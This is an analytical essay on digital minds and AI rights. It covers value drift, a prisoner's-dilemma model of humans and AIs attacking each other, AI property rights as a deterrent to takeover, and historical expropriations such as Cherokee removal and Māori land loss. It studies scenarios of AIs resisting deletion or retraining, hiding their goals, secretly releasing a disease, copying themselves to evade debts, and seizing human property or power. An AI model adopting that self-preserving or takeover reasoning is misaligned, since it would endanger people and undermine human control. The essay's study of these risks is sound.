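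Values are most likely to last if engineers get them right early and can carry them into new designs, and if some authority is strong enough to stop selfish lineages from multiplying and outsiders from editing minds. They are more likely to drift if many companies and countries compete, each free to alter its minds and reluctant to fall behind. A world could also go through both conditions in turn. Shulman expects ems to try to form a global authority to escape ruinous competition, but fears that competition may give them inhuman values before they succeed. He therefore considers the careful selection, testing and upbringing of the first ems most important.

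Stability can also be dangerous, since exact copying would preserve a tyrant's police as faithfully as a constitution. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making many permanent choices early, especially choices that remove the desire to reconsider them. This is hard to reconcile with a majority designed never to give up people's entitlements. One possible compromise would be to fix only a short list of protections, such as people's lives and a basic income, and let later generations revise everything else, though the short list would still have to be right.

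### Whether the fear is a prejudice

Human values drift as well. A devout farmer from 1600 might be horrified by how his descendants live, yet few people think he had the right to control their beliefs. Someone who accepts that the humans of 2600 may have strange values, but wants to prevent the values of digital minds from ever changing, seems to apply a double standard.

Shulman and Bostrom recommend asking whether we would accept the same treatment for humans in a similar position. If humans could make a billion adult copies of themselves within a few years and choose each batch's loyalties, other people would probably demand some say in those loyalties. They would be responding to how fast and deliberate the change was, whether the copies were humans or machines.

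A digital population would also have different needs from humans. Even a selfish future generation of humans would keep farms and a tolerable climate, which a digital population could do without. The concern applies equally to an em with thoroughly human values, because it too would live on hardware and electricity. Distrusting a digital mind merely because it was made of silicon would be prejudice, but the concern here is based on its ability to survive on a planet where people couldn't.

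The difference in needs doesn't justify every precaution. A government that deleted any digital mind with unfamiliar opinions would be destroying its possible successors out of fear that they might outdo it, and if those minds had moral status, it would be killing them. Bostrom and Shulman add that restraint is also prudent, because later and more powerful digital minds may judge people by how they treated the early ones. They suggest that AI systems restricted for public safety may be owed compensation. Developers could save copies of these systems so that they could receive it once the danger had passed.

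### What present AI systems can show

There is no free digital population to observe, so researchers can only test related behaviour. They can ask a model to choose between helping a person and helping another AI system, or let several agents draw on a simulated fishery that collapses if they take too much. A bad result would be a warning about that model under those conditions, but a good one would be harder to interpret, because the developer trained the model to be helpful and an agent that takes too few simulated fish doesn't lose the computer it runs on.

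Cases in which real agents act together without permission resemble the danger more closely, because they can show whether copies can coordinate without being told to. But these cases can't show whether the agents would want land or power for themselves, since an agent may break a rule to finish a task its developers gave it and have no further aim once the task is over.

An experiment on value drift would have to run for many generations. Researchers could start with agents that reliably gave up some income to protect simulated people, fill each new generation with copies of the highest earners, and allow small changes to their goals. They could then measure whether the protection declined, how fast, and whether restoring saved versions slowed the decline. The results would help test the assumptions behind the table above. However, the experiment would not reproduce the conditions of a free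 population, because the researchers would own the computers and could end it at any time.

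## Trade and legal rights for AIs

Trade might protect people even from digital minds that don't care about them. A shopkeeper who dislikes his customers still has a reason not to rob them, because he would lose their business. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein apply this idea to AI systems whose goals conflict with ours. They propose giving such systems private-law rights, the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. Corporations already have these rights, so courts wouldn't need to decide whether an AI system is conscious before granting them.

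The proposal concerns systems of roughly human ability that can predict what others will do and plan around it. People could switch off much weaker systems, and much stronger ones might not need to bargain.

### Why each side would attack first

Today a company owns its AI system and may delete or retrain it at will. It would often have good reason to, since a system whose goals overlap 40% with the company's is worth less than a replacement whose goals overlap 80%. But a system can't achieve its goals once it is deleted, so it has a reason to resist. The system also has a reason to disable the police, because they would side with the company. The company would benefit from the shutdown, but everyone would share the risk of retaliation.

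Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a game between humans and AIs. Each side chooses once whether to attack or ignore the other. For humans, attacking means deleting, retraining or completely controlling the AIs. For AIs, it means anything that permanently stops humans from interfering. A limited attack would invite a counterattack, so each side would try to disable the other for good. The table gives the payoffs in arbitrary units.

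| | Humans attack | Humans ignore AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore humans | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever humans do, AIs do better by attacking. They get a payoff of 1,000 instead of 0 if humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if humans don't. The same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

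The figures are invented, and at this stage only their order matters. They are based on the assumptions that the winner takes the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of those resources, and that striking first is an advantage. If defence were easier than attack, the two sides might safely ignore each other without any new rights. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. Threatening punishment does not help in this game, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose by breaking the law.

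### How small trades change the best move

Humans and AIs couldn't solve the problem by signing a promise not to attack each other, because if the AIs broke it and won, no human court would be left to hear the case. But courts can enforce ordinary contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked, and make another deal the following week.

In Salib and Goldstein's example, a seller has goods worth 1 to her and 6 to the buyer, who offers to pay 3. If the trade goes through, each side gains 3. Without an enforceable contract, either could get 5 by cheating, so neither trusts the other and each is left with 1. If a court makes cheaters pay damages, cheating yields only 2, so both sides prefer to trade honestly.

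Each trade earns a side only 3, compared with 5,000 for a successful attack, but the two sides can trade repeatedly, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001. If both expect to trade for at least that long, neither gains by attacking a partner who is willing to trade. Attacking is still the best response to an attacker, so each side has to trust the other not to attack. Salib and Goldstein think a law granting the rights would help by showing AIs that people intend to cooperate.

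They leave impatience out of the model and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is true only if the impatience is mild. Suppose each side values every trade 0.1% less than the one before, either because it prefers early rewards or because the relationship might end. All future trade is then worth 3,000, however long it continues, and attacking is worth more. Trading and attacking are worth the same when the discount is 0.06% per trade. With one trade a day, that is about 20% a year, and many traders are more patient than that. With one trade a month, it is 0.7% a year, and few traders are patient enough.

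Fast minds might find it particularly hard to wait. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed experiences 2.7 years between daily trades. If it discounted rewards by 1% for each year it experienced, all its future trade would be worth only about 110. It could raise that figure by trading with many people at once.

An AI would also have less reason to wait if it expected someone to change its goals before the rewards arrived. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites researchers who question whether language models have stable preferences at all.

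The model overstates how much contracts contribute to peace. Under its figures, two sides that never traded would still earn 1 a round by keeping what they had, and after 5,001 rounds they too would have earned more than an attacker. Much of the incentive for peace therefore comes from the large number of future rounds, and contracts mainly reduce how many rounds it takes for peace to earn more than attacking. The model also fixes the gain from attacking at 5,000, even though trade makes both sides richer and so would give an attacker more to take.

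Some evidence from human conflicts suggests that trade promotes peace. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A review of studies on trade and war found that about twice as many linked trade to peace as found the opposite. But Britain and Germany traded heavily before they went to war in 1914, and human trading partners do not usually expect to stop needing each other, while AIs might expect to stop needing humans.

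### Why contracts rather than kindness or votes

People who argue for AI rights often want protection from mistreatment, such as a ban on needless deletion. Salib and Goldstein also model this case, in which a company could still make its AI work constantly for human goals but would have to treat it somewhat better. If the AI obeyed, it would get 1,500 and humans would get 3,500. The AI would prefer this to the 1,000 it could expect from war, so there would be peace. But people would be safe only while they kept exploiting the AIs, because if they became kinder and left the AIs alone, the AIs could gain 5,000 by attacking.

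Even that peace depends on the exact figures. Suppose a surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. To make AIs prefer obedience to war, humans would have to give them more than 1,000, which would leave humans with less than 2,999. Humans could get 3,000 by leaving the AIs alone, but AIs left alone would do best by attacking. No level of protection solves the problem. AIs would also doubt that humans would keep making a concession from which humans gained nothing, whereas a contract benefits both sides.

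The right to make contracts depends on the other two private-law rights. An AI has little reason to work for money that its owner can seize, and it can't bargain freely with someone who may legally destroy it. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the Portuguese Inquisition, which took the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners couldn't collect debts from imprisoned merchants, so they became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese at all.

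They make no firm recommendation on voting rights. They think these rights may do more to redistribute wealth than to create it, and they point out that foreign companies' contracts are secure even though the companies cannot vote. They oppose giving AIs rights to privacy, self-improvement or reproduction, because AIs could use these rights to gain power quickly or in secret.

### The duties that would come with the rights

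Giving AIs rights would make it possible to enforce duties on them, because a court can fine an AI that owns something or bar it from certain kinds of business, as it might disbar a dishonest lawyer. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to invest in weapons and political influence. AIs might also have to record how they used their computing power, cooperate with inspectors and hand over copies of their weights, the numbers that determine an AI's behavior.

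Ordinary damages would be too small to enforce these duties. An AI that secretly learned to design weapons might not have harmed anybody yet, so a court that awarded damages only for actual harm would award nothing. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how far the offence moved the AI towards power that nobody could control. They admit that excessive penalties could also make honest trade impossible.

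Another possible rule would stop AIs from getting better at the jobs people still do best. AIs would then still have a reason to trade with people. But people would have to do without better machines in those jobs, and a country that ignored the rule could sell the same work more cheaply.

### What people would have to sell

The argument works only if people have something that AIs want to buy. Suppose both sides discount future payoffs by 0.03% a round. When an AI earns 3 a round from trade, peace is worth 10,000 to it and a surprise attack is worth 5,000. If human work loses half its value to the AI and the AI earns only 1.5 a round, peace and attack are worth the same. If people have nothing left to sell and the AI earns 1 a round from its own goods, peace is worth 3,333 and the AI does better by attacking.

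Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay valuable for longer than many people expect. Robots may remain worse than people at some delicate jobs, and AIs trained on human writing might prefer to have people do certain things. Even once AIs are better at everything, they argue, comparative advantage could keep human work valuable. They imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. Its chips can't search for primes while they are controlling a repair robot, so it pays people to maintain its servers.

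Trade protects people only if the AI's scarcest resource is something they don't need. People can live without advanced chips but not without energy. A digital population that grew quickly would probably run short of chips first and energy later, so trade would protect people best in the early years. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would do better to take over the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark". They reply that a capable AI might solve its energy shortage by building fusion reactors, but waste heat would still eventually limit energy use on Earth.

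Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee people a living wage, as the example of invoices and telephone calls showed. But people could also sell land, chips and other property that AIs want. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that these sales give AIs a reason to keep the peace only until people have sold what they own. Others have tried to revise the argument so that it doesn't depend on human labour.

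### Cheating that nobody sees

Contracts and fines deter only offences that are likely to be detected. Critics of AI property rights imagine an AI whose human business partners are mismanaging their side of a contract. The AI could expect to double its wealth if they fell ill and died, so it considers secretly releasing a disease. Suppose it has $100 million and a 40% chance of being caught, in which case it would lose everything. Its expected wealth is $120 million if it releases the disease and $100 million if it doesn't. The penalty would deter it only if the chance of detection were above 50%.

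Supporters of these rights reply that human societies contain many people with conflicting aims, and most of them obey the law because they would seldom gain by breaking it. Critics think this overlooks how strongly most people want to fit in, a motive an AI might lack. AIs also don't catch human diseases, so they could survive some crimes that would endanger a human criminal.

Some harmful cooperation involves no obvious crime. Hadfield and Koh report that separate pricing programs have learned in experiments to keep prices above the competitive level, and they cite evidence from German petrol stations after algorithmic pricing arrived there in 2017. Agents might also base their decisions on each other's source code. Two programs that can do this can cooperate even in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because each can check what the other will do. AIs might use this ability to make reliable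 promises to each other but not to people, who would find it much harder to read a trained system's intentions from its code.

### When the balance of power shifts

Salib and Goldstein also give a simpler example of why war is usually a bad choice. In it, fighting destroys 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest, so each expects to get 40%. Both sides would do better under any peaceful split that gave each more than 40%. The first row of the table uses their figures, and the other rows apply the same arithmetic to stronger AIs.

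| AIs' chance of winning | Resources destroyed | AIs' expected share from war | Humans' expected share from war | Humans' share in a peaceful split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40–60% |
| 90% | 20% | 72% | 8% | 8–28% |
| 99% | 2% | 97% | 1% | 1–3% |

In the last row, peace is still possible, but people keep at most 3% of resources. They might give up the rest by contract, after an AI pointed out what would happen if they refused. Critics call bargains like this extortion. Avoiding war therefore doesn't guarantee that people keep enough land and energy to live on.

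A rapid shift in power could also cause a war before the shift is complete. Suppose people are in the position shown in the first row and expect to be in the second within a few years. They can expect 40% of resources if they fight now, but at most 28% if they wait. AIs may promise to be generous later, but no court could hold them to it. If AIs expect people to attack, the AIs have a reason to attack first.

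Salib and Goldstein reply that trade makes the total larger. If total wealth grew fivefold, 8% of it would be worth as much as 40% is now. That is a good answer for medicines and software, but there won't be five times as much land, and people with 8% of the land might struggle to feed themselves.

Salib and Goldstein also suggest ways to keep a war damaging for AIs. A system for shutting down dangerous AIs needn't be completely reliable to deter them, and people could prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. Losing these chips would hurt AIs more than people, who can do most of their computing on ordinary hardware. The threat would be much weaker once AIs had factories that people couldn't reach. People might also improve their own abilities, perhaps with brain implants, so that they remained useful and were harder to defeat.

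### The case for withholding the rights

An AI with property could buy the means to overpower people. Without breaking any law, it could rent more computers, pay for research to make itself smarter, and hire lobbyists. Salib and Goldstein take this worry seriously, but they think the rights would raise the overall danger only if an AI of roughly human ability used them to become so powerful that it no longer feared a war or gained from trade. Otherwise, they think, the rights would at worst delay a conflict that was coming anyway.

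This conclusion depends on their assumption that conflict is almost certain without the rights. If people had an 80% chance of keeping AIs under control until engineers could check the AIs' motives, the rights would have to bring the risk of disaster below 20% to be worth granting. Salib and Goldstein answer that AIs weak enough to control would gain little from property. They think an AI that needed only some extra money to become a threat would already be hard to control, since it could persuade people to help it or copy itself onto other computers. But an AI that can legally rent a data centre is more dangerous than one that might escape with difficulty.

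An alternative to early rights is to withhold the rights to own property and make contracts until researchers can show that a system's goals are safe. Any secret bank account would then be evidence that something was wrong. Supporters of early rights object that this gives an AI with unusual goals a strong reason to hide them, whereas an AI that could pursue its goals openly might admit to them. They also argue that early rights would do little harm if AIs turned out to be well-meaning, because such AIs could give their earnings to people. Critics reply that, whatever the law allows, an AI will want to hide its plans if it could gain by breaking the law.

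Salib and Goldstein would rather grant the rights too early than too late. They expect people to withdraw the rights if AIs attempt a takeover and fail. This assumes that some frightening event would alert people while they could still act. A digital population that slowly bought up most of the world's power stations might never cause such an event. In a model by the economists Ely and Szentes, which Hadfield and Koh describe, machines can produce either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some machines copy themselves unusually fast, and buyers can't reliably tell which ones. These machines spread, without any attack, until the whole economy consists of machines making machines and human consumption falls to zero.

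AIs could also get these rights before they can use them well. In most American states, children can cancel their contracts, because they might agree to foolish terms. Salib and Goldstein note that today's AI systems sometimes make bad bargains too, and cite a chatbot that a customer talked into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order.

### Suing an agent that can copy or delete itself

If AIs can own property and make contracts, courts need to know which AI they are dealing with. Salib and Goldstein leave open how to count AIs, though they think copies that share the same goals and can coordinate would act as one decision-maker. Courts would need a more definite rule, because an AI could borrow $1 million, send the money to a copy of itself and then delete the original. The lender would have a valid contract with a borrower that no longer exists, and the copy holding the money would never have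 signed it.

Bankruptcy law offers part of an answer, since courts can often recover assets that a debtor gave away to escape creditors. To do the same with AIs, a court would need a registry of which running copies belonged to each legal person, what they owned and where they ran. All the copies belonging to one legal person could share responsibility for its debts. A copy that wanted to become independent could register the separation and take a fair share of the debts, as a divorcing couple divides a mortgage. Data centres would have to refuse to run unregistered copies, or an AI could escape the system by moving.

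The registry could also require an AI to deposit a saved version of itself and its records before deleting itself, so that a court could find out what it had known. The records might still be incomplete, because, as Hadfield and Koh warn, an agent might gain an advantage by choosing not to remember something. Their list of open questions for economists includes what legal infrastructure would encourage agents to behave well.

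An AI might also give its riskiest work to a copy with little money. If a copy that owns $10,000 does a job with a 1% chance of causing $10 million of harm, the expected harm is $100,000, but the copy expects to lose only $100. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer covering the full loss would charge at least $100,000, so the copy would take the job only if it was worth at least that much.

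Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI systems. Idaho did so in 2022, and a Utah law of 2024 forbids government bodies to grant or recognise it. In 2025, Ohio legislators introduced House Bill 469, which would declare AI systems nonsentient and prevent them from owning property or serving as company officers. People and companies would remain responsible for any harm the systems cause. Rules like these make it easier for a victim to find someone to sue, but they also leave AIs as property that their owners may delete. Salib and Goldstein's game starts from this situation.

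## Property law when people produce nothing

Suppose digital minds do every job better and more cheaply than people, and people live as rentiers, on income from property (rent, dividends and interest) instead of work. Digital minds would lose no useful labour by robbing them. Hanson nevertheless argued that they would leave people's property alone, because they would need the same property law to deal with each other. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* revived the argument at the end of 2025. Neither writer assumes that digital minds care about people, or shares Salib and Goldstein's assumption that digital minds want to buy human work.

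### One law for everyone

In 2009, Hanson asked his students what sort of robots they would like to live with. Most wanted weak, stupid robots that were easy to kill. In his blog post *Prefer Law to Values*, he compared the choice to picking a country to move to. Nobody looks for a country full of sickly and stupid people. A worker wants neighbours who value his skills and don't rob him. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she cares mostly about low prices and safety from theft. Hanson thinks people will be in the retiree's position once robots far surpass them, and that they would be safest if robots settled disputes with people under the same law robots used among themselves.

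Commenters replied that the robots might exterminate everyone. In *Let’s Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson answered the next day that everyone under 65 could likewise kill the retired and divide their savings. One reason they don't is that such a plan is hard to organise, so the victims would have to be rich enough to justify the effort. Another is that a second robbery would be easier to organise than the first, so everyone would fear being next. A group with friends and business partners throughout society is even harder to rob, because its members would hear of the plan early and could retaliate or propose a different victim.

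Hanson therefore repeated his 1994 advice to let digital minds live and trade among people. *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that people and digital minds should use the same institutions, with as few formal distinctions between the two groups as possible. If one land registry recorded both human and digital owners, a court that stopped recognising human titles would cast doubt on the digital owners' titles too. A separate registry for people would be much easier to close.

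Suppose digital owners could take everything people own without a fight, but doing so created some chance that they would later lose everything themselves. On average, they would gain only if that chance were smaller than people's share of total wealth. In the earlier example of human and digital investors, people started with 90% of all capital, so digital owners would have gained on average by robbing them even with an 80% risk of ruin. By the fifteenth year people held 0.4%, and a risk of one in 250 would cancel the gain. People would therefore be in most danger early on, when digital minds were already strong but people still owned most of the wealth. Later, people's safety would depend on whether robbing them created a risk of that size for the digital owners.

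### Why AIs might fear being next

Assadi works for Mechanize, the automation company that expects small human holdings to pay for a comfortable retirement. He would give property rights to AIs whose goals stay consistent across settings, but he thinks the models of late 2025 did not yet have such goals.

Assadi illustrates his argument with Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and win any war that followed. Each American would gain about $3,000. Affection for Alaskans is part of why the other states don't do this, but he thinks the main reason is that everyone would wonder which state was next. People who expect to lose what they build stop building, so there would soon be less to buy.

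In a digital economy, the AIs with the most to fear from weak property rights would be those that expected to become obsolete. Suppose there were three grades of AI, all more capable than people. If the top grade robbed people because people no longer did anything useful, the lowest grade would know that it would later be robbed for the same reason. Even the top grade might expect better AIs to replace it. An obsolete AI would live on its savings, as people would, and would need the same law to protect them.

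Assadi denies that this requires human instincts. He notes that hunter-gatherers expect a successful hunter to share his kill, and may ridicule, exile or even murder one who refuses. Modern property rights came later, because they help large societies to organise work. This history supports his claim that AIs could adopt property rights too. But foragers share meat partly because hunting depends so much on luck, so how useful property rights are depends on how a society produces things. A digital economy might be different enough to need other rules.

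Assadi also expects property rights to improve AI systems' motives. If an AI could keep its wages, a company would recover its training costs only by building an AI that wanted to pay them back. In episode 48 of his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan objected that a company able to do this could presumably make the AI want other things too, so people would hardly need property law for protection. Assadi replied that the earliest AIs may be easy to shape while later ones drift away from their makers' intentions. People could rely on the AIs' motives at first and on the law later. If companies couldn't make AIs that repaid them, they would stop building AIs, which he considers an advantage.

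### A rule that protects only the useful

Filan's main objection was that people in this future, unlike Alaskans, are not useful. AIs could protect the property of anyone who works. Only people would then lose theirs, and an AI with a job would have no reason to feel threatened.

Assadi answered that such a rule threatens anyone who will one day stop working. AIs might even want to retire, though his argument doesn't depend on that. Filan then supposed that the best AIs could never become obsolete and did 60% of the work, while lesser AIs did the rest. Assadi thought the lesser AIs might strike or demand higher wages if they saw people robbed, and the best AIs could then lose more than they gained.

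The best AIs might prefer to destroy the lesser ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, an option no human conqueror has had. Assadi pointed out that a computer is easier to wreck than a field, so the lesser AIs could threaten to blow up their own data centre. He also expects small AIs to remain the cheapest way to do simple work, in which case the best AIs would have to replace the ones they had destroyed.

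These replies give AIs a reason to reject Filan's rule, but AIs could write a narrower one that protected everything an owner had earned by working. A retired AI would keep its savings, and so would a person who had worked before the machines took over, but her grandchildren could lose whatever they inherited. AIs would also have less to fear if engineers could keep upgrading them. Assadi asked why engineers couldn't upgrade people too. Filan suspected that this would be harder, because developers can design an AI to be easy to upgrade, while the brain didn't evolve to be.

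People's treatment of animals suggests that fear of later being treated the same way can be a weak motive. Filan observed that people kill pigs even though more powerful AIs might one day treat people as people treat pigs. Assadi said that pigs can't keep an agreement, and that most people have never considered how later AIs might judge them. AIs would know from the start that more advanced AIs were coming. But people who work on AI risk have thought about this a great deal, and Filan has the impression that most of them still eat meat.

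Filan also worried that if one AI succeeded in seizing human property, the rest would be encouraged to try. If each AI independently has a 0.5% chance of trying, the chance that at least one tries is 39% among 100 AIs and 99% among 1,000. Assadi found this somewhat concerning. He hoped that AIs would police one another, because each thief would endanger all the other owners.

### When AIs could safely break the rule

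Assadi accepts that the argument fails if a single AI becomes powerful enough to do without everyone else. An AI that could kill people and build its own factories within days would have no partners to frighten. An AI might become this powerful if it could speed up its own improvement. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth in which the outcome depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles.

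Each doubling of total effort takes twice as much new work as the previous one, but AI researchers running on the improved software work 2^r times as fast, so the time per doubling is multiplied by 2^(1−r). If r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and progress keeps accelerating. If r is 0.5, each takes 1.4 times as long, and progress keeps slowing.

Assadi thinks there are about even odds that r has been above 1 recently, though the estimates are very noisy. But past research had a growing supply of chips and data, while a sudden software explosion would have to use existing chips and generate its own data. He therefore puts the chance of such an explosion at 5–10%, which is his personal judgement, not a result of the model. He told Filan that the risk of extinction or enslavement would be about 5–10% if people followed his advice, and perhaps twice that if they didn't.

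If there is no explosion, he expects AI abilities to develop unevenly. When he wrote, systems that could solve olympiad mathematics problems still struggled to book a flight. AIs would need people for some tasks for a long time, and meanwhile they would buy shares and land and come to depend on human courts. This requires the law to let them own property during that period. Otherwise, they may stop needing people before they have any stake in property law.

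AIs could also do without property law if they were so good at reaching agreements that they never needed courts. Assadi doubts this, because even perfectly rational parties can fail to agree when each has secrets or can't bind itself to keep a promise. Reading each other's code wouldn't solve this, since nobody can reliably tell from a trained network's code what it will do. The parties could jointly build a treaty bot, an AI that enforces their agreement, but it might contain hidden flaws.

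Assadi also doesn't think that superior organisation alone leads to theft. Amazon is far better organised than a man selling ice cream on a beach, who could probably never understand its contracts, but it doesn't take his cart. Filan suggested that people might be more like ants, which can't understand even a simple offer. Assadi replied that people already understand ownership and can keep using its simple forms while AIs use complicated ones. However, the ice cream seller can call police who don't work for Amazon, and people would have no such independent protection if AIs staffed the police.

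The last exception is a rule that protects all AIs and excludes all people because they are people. Such a rule would not threaten even obsolete AIs. Assadi thinks future conflicts are more likely to be between mixed groups of people and AIs, or between rival groups of AIs. Most ways of dividing humanity have never led to a war, let alone a war of extermination. He thinks people would make a division between people and AIs more likely by denying AIs rights. In Haiti, for example, the ruler Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the remaining French in 1804, after the slave revolution.

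In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan expects the division to appear anyway if digital minds are psychologically human. He argues that emulations would develop a separate identity and social life within a few of their own generations. Robbery would also be most tempting then, because people would still hold most of the wealth.

### Upheavals at digital speed

Hanson hoped in *The Age of Em* that emulations would treat people as their retirees. He admitted that young people expect to grow old, whereas emulations don't expect to become human. But some emulations would also be retired, and they would be vulnerable to many of the same abuses as people. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) counts these slow-running retirees as people's allies, because wars and revolutions would threaten both.

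In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan objected that emulations would have many generations to change their minds. He calculated that if each generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance would be about 40% per calendar year. His figure implies 100 generations a year. At 1,000 times human speed, a calendar year contains only 40 generations of 25 years each, which lowers the chance to 18%. If a generation lasts 100 years, about as long as Hanson expects an emulation's career to last, the chance is 5% per calendar year. Even then, people would have about even odds of losing their property within fourteen calendar years.

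In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. Caplan asked him whether the calculation was wrong, and maintained that it made people likely to be wiped out after one year, though by his own figure the chance would be 40% after one year and nearly two in three after two. Caplan expects companies to copy docile people, in which case he thinks emulations would pose no serious threat.

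Bostrom and Shulman argue more generally that any war or revolution among digital minds could make people lose their property, even if it wasn't about people. Suppose digital minds have one major upheaval for every century they experience. The table shows how often upheavals would then happen in calendar time, and what chance a person would need of keeping her property through each one to have a 90% chance of keeping it for 80 years.

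| Speed of digital minds | Time between upheavals | Upheavals in 80 years | Highest acceptable risk of losing property in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 100 years | 0.8 | 12% |
| 260 times human speed | 20 weeks | 208 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1,000 times human speed | 5 weeks | 800 | 1 in 7,600 |

No human legal system has been through 800 revolutions and wars, so the last row has no historical precedent. If each upheaval carried a 1% chance that people would lose their property, their chance of keeping it would be about 90% after one year, 60% after five and 0.03% after 80. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that human security requires "ultra-stable peace and socioeconomic protections".

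The calculation assumes that upheavals depend on how much time digital minds experience, but they may depend instead on how much the economy changes. Today's economy doubles about every fifteen years, so one upheaval a century means one for every six or seven doublings. If a digital economy doubled monthly, the same rate would mean one upheaval every six or seven months, or three or four during a two-year emulation era instead of about twenty. Wars also take calendar time when armies need new factories or have to cross an ocean. People would be much safer on these assumptions, but a person would still live through more upheavals in a decade than any European country has had in several centuries.

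### What past expropriations cost, and who paid

Assadi's main evidence that theft ruins an economy comes from Russia. Between 1918 and 1921, under a policy called War Communism, the Bolsheviks took over industry without compensation, requisitioned food from peasants and suppressed private trade. He says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their population.

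Economic historians agree that the collapse was enormous. *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison 2011) estimated Russia's national income for every year from 1913 to 1928. It found that the economy did somewhat better in the First World War than scholars had thought, and worse in the civil war. An earlier version, *Russia's Real National Income*, identifies the worse period as War Communism. But the confiscations and the civil war happened at the same time, so these totals don't show how much damage each did.

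Human rentiers would grow nothing, so they would be less like the peasants, whom the Bolsheviks also robbed, than like the landlords who lost their estates after the revolution of 1917. In 1921 the government adopted the New Economic Policy, which let peasants sell their surplus grain again. Production recovered, though Markevich and Harrison find that the country did not fully make up its losses. The government had restored incentives for people who worked, but the landlords, who had lived on rent, never got their estates back.

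Assadi points out that conquerors have often let the conquered keep much of their property. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles. According to one story, the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn their farms into pasture until an adviser persuaded them to tax the farmers instead. In each case, though, the conquerors needed the conquered to pay taxes or help govern. People who produced nothing would have little to offer a digital ruler except the property they already had.

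Assadi considers Tasmania the clearest case of a total expropriation that benefited those who carried it out. Rising seas had cut the island off about 12,000 years earlier, and its small population had gradually lost many of its tools. British colonists killed many of the islanders in the fighting of the 1820s and early 1830s and moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many died. Assadi says the colonists had no Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. But in 1846 some of the survivors petitioned Queen Victoria, saying they had given up their country under an agreement with the governor and had kept their side of it. If so, the colony did have someone to negotiate with, and it broke the agreement with little harm to itself.

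Assadi concludes that people will be safest if AIs join their legal system gradually. The removal of the Cherokees from the American South-East is a harder case for this view, because the Cherokees had treaties with the United States and had adopted many of its institutions. *Cherokee Removal* lists a written constitution, a newspaper, roads and mills. *Evidence of Surplus Production in the Cherokee Nation Prior to Removal* (Wishart, 1995) found that most Cherokee households grew more food than they needed. These achievements showed that the Cherokees meant to stay, which made white settlers more determined to remove them. The discovery of gold on Cherokee land in 1829 added to the pressure for removal. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the removal went ahead.

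Assadi argues that the policy was irrational even for the United States. President Jefferson had encouraged tribes to take up intensive farming so that they would need less land and give up the rest, in what Assadi calls a semi-coerced sale. He thinks this was working until President Jackson abandoned it. Other tribes then had good reason to distrust American promises, and Assadi says this distrust made later wars longer and more expensive.

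The costs of Cherokee removal were certainly large. The blogger profleroy (2018) reports in *March of Tears* that the treaty of 1835 paid the Cherokees $5 million for 7,882,240 acres, or about 63 cents an acre. Gregg and Wishart (2012) estimate in *The price of Cherokee removal* that the Cherokees' largest loss was the part of the land's value they were not paid for, followed by lost farm output. They put the deaths well below the usual figure of 4,000, but find that removal cost the Cherokees more than any major war has cost Americans, relative to a year's income. American taxpayers bore about 44% of the total cost to both sides.

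The settlers and planters who got the land profited greatly. Bunk's *Justice*, the text of an exhibit on Indian removal, says that removal cost more than 40 times the original estimate and opened the way for the cotton economy. Mississippi and Alabama soon had more millionaires per head than any other state, and enslaved people did the work that produced this wealth. An expropriation can therefore go ahead even if it costs a country more than it brings in, if the people who gain can make others pay.

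Indian removal also didn't make white Americans' property less secure. Jenkins and Gray (2023) note that the Congress that passed the Indian Removal Act also passed the Preemption Act of 1830, which protected settlers on unsurveyed land from speculators and claim jumpers. White farmers could see who the victims were and had little reason to think they would be next. This is the most serious historical evidence against the slippery slope argument, because AIs could distinguish humans from themselves just as clearly.

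The Treaty of Waitangi of 1840 promised the Māori of New Zealand possession of their lands for as long as they wished to keep them. At the time, New Zealand had about 2,000 settlers and perhaps 80,000 Māori. By the end of the 1850s the settlers were in the majority, and in 1863 their parliament passed a law allowing the government to confiscate the land of tribes it considered to be in rebellion. The government took more than a million hectares, some of it from tribes that had not fought.

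Māori lost much more land through sales than through confiscation. From 1865, a Native Land Court converted tribes' common land into titles held by named individuals, who could then sell. Owners often had to pay for surveys and for long stays in town during the hearings, and many sold land to settle the debts. Māori still had a treaty and a court, but the settlers' parliament wrote the court's rules.

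### Ruin by lawful means

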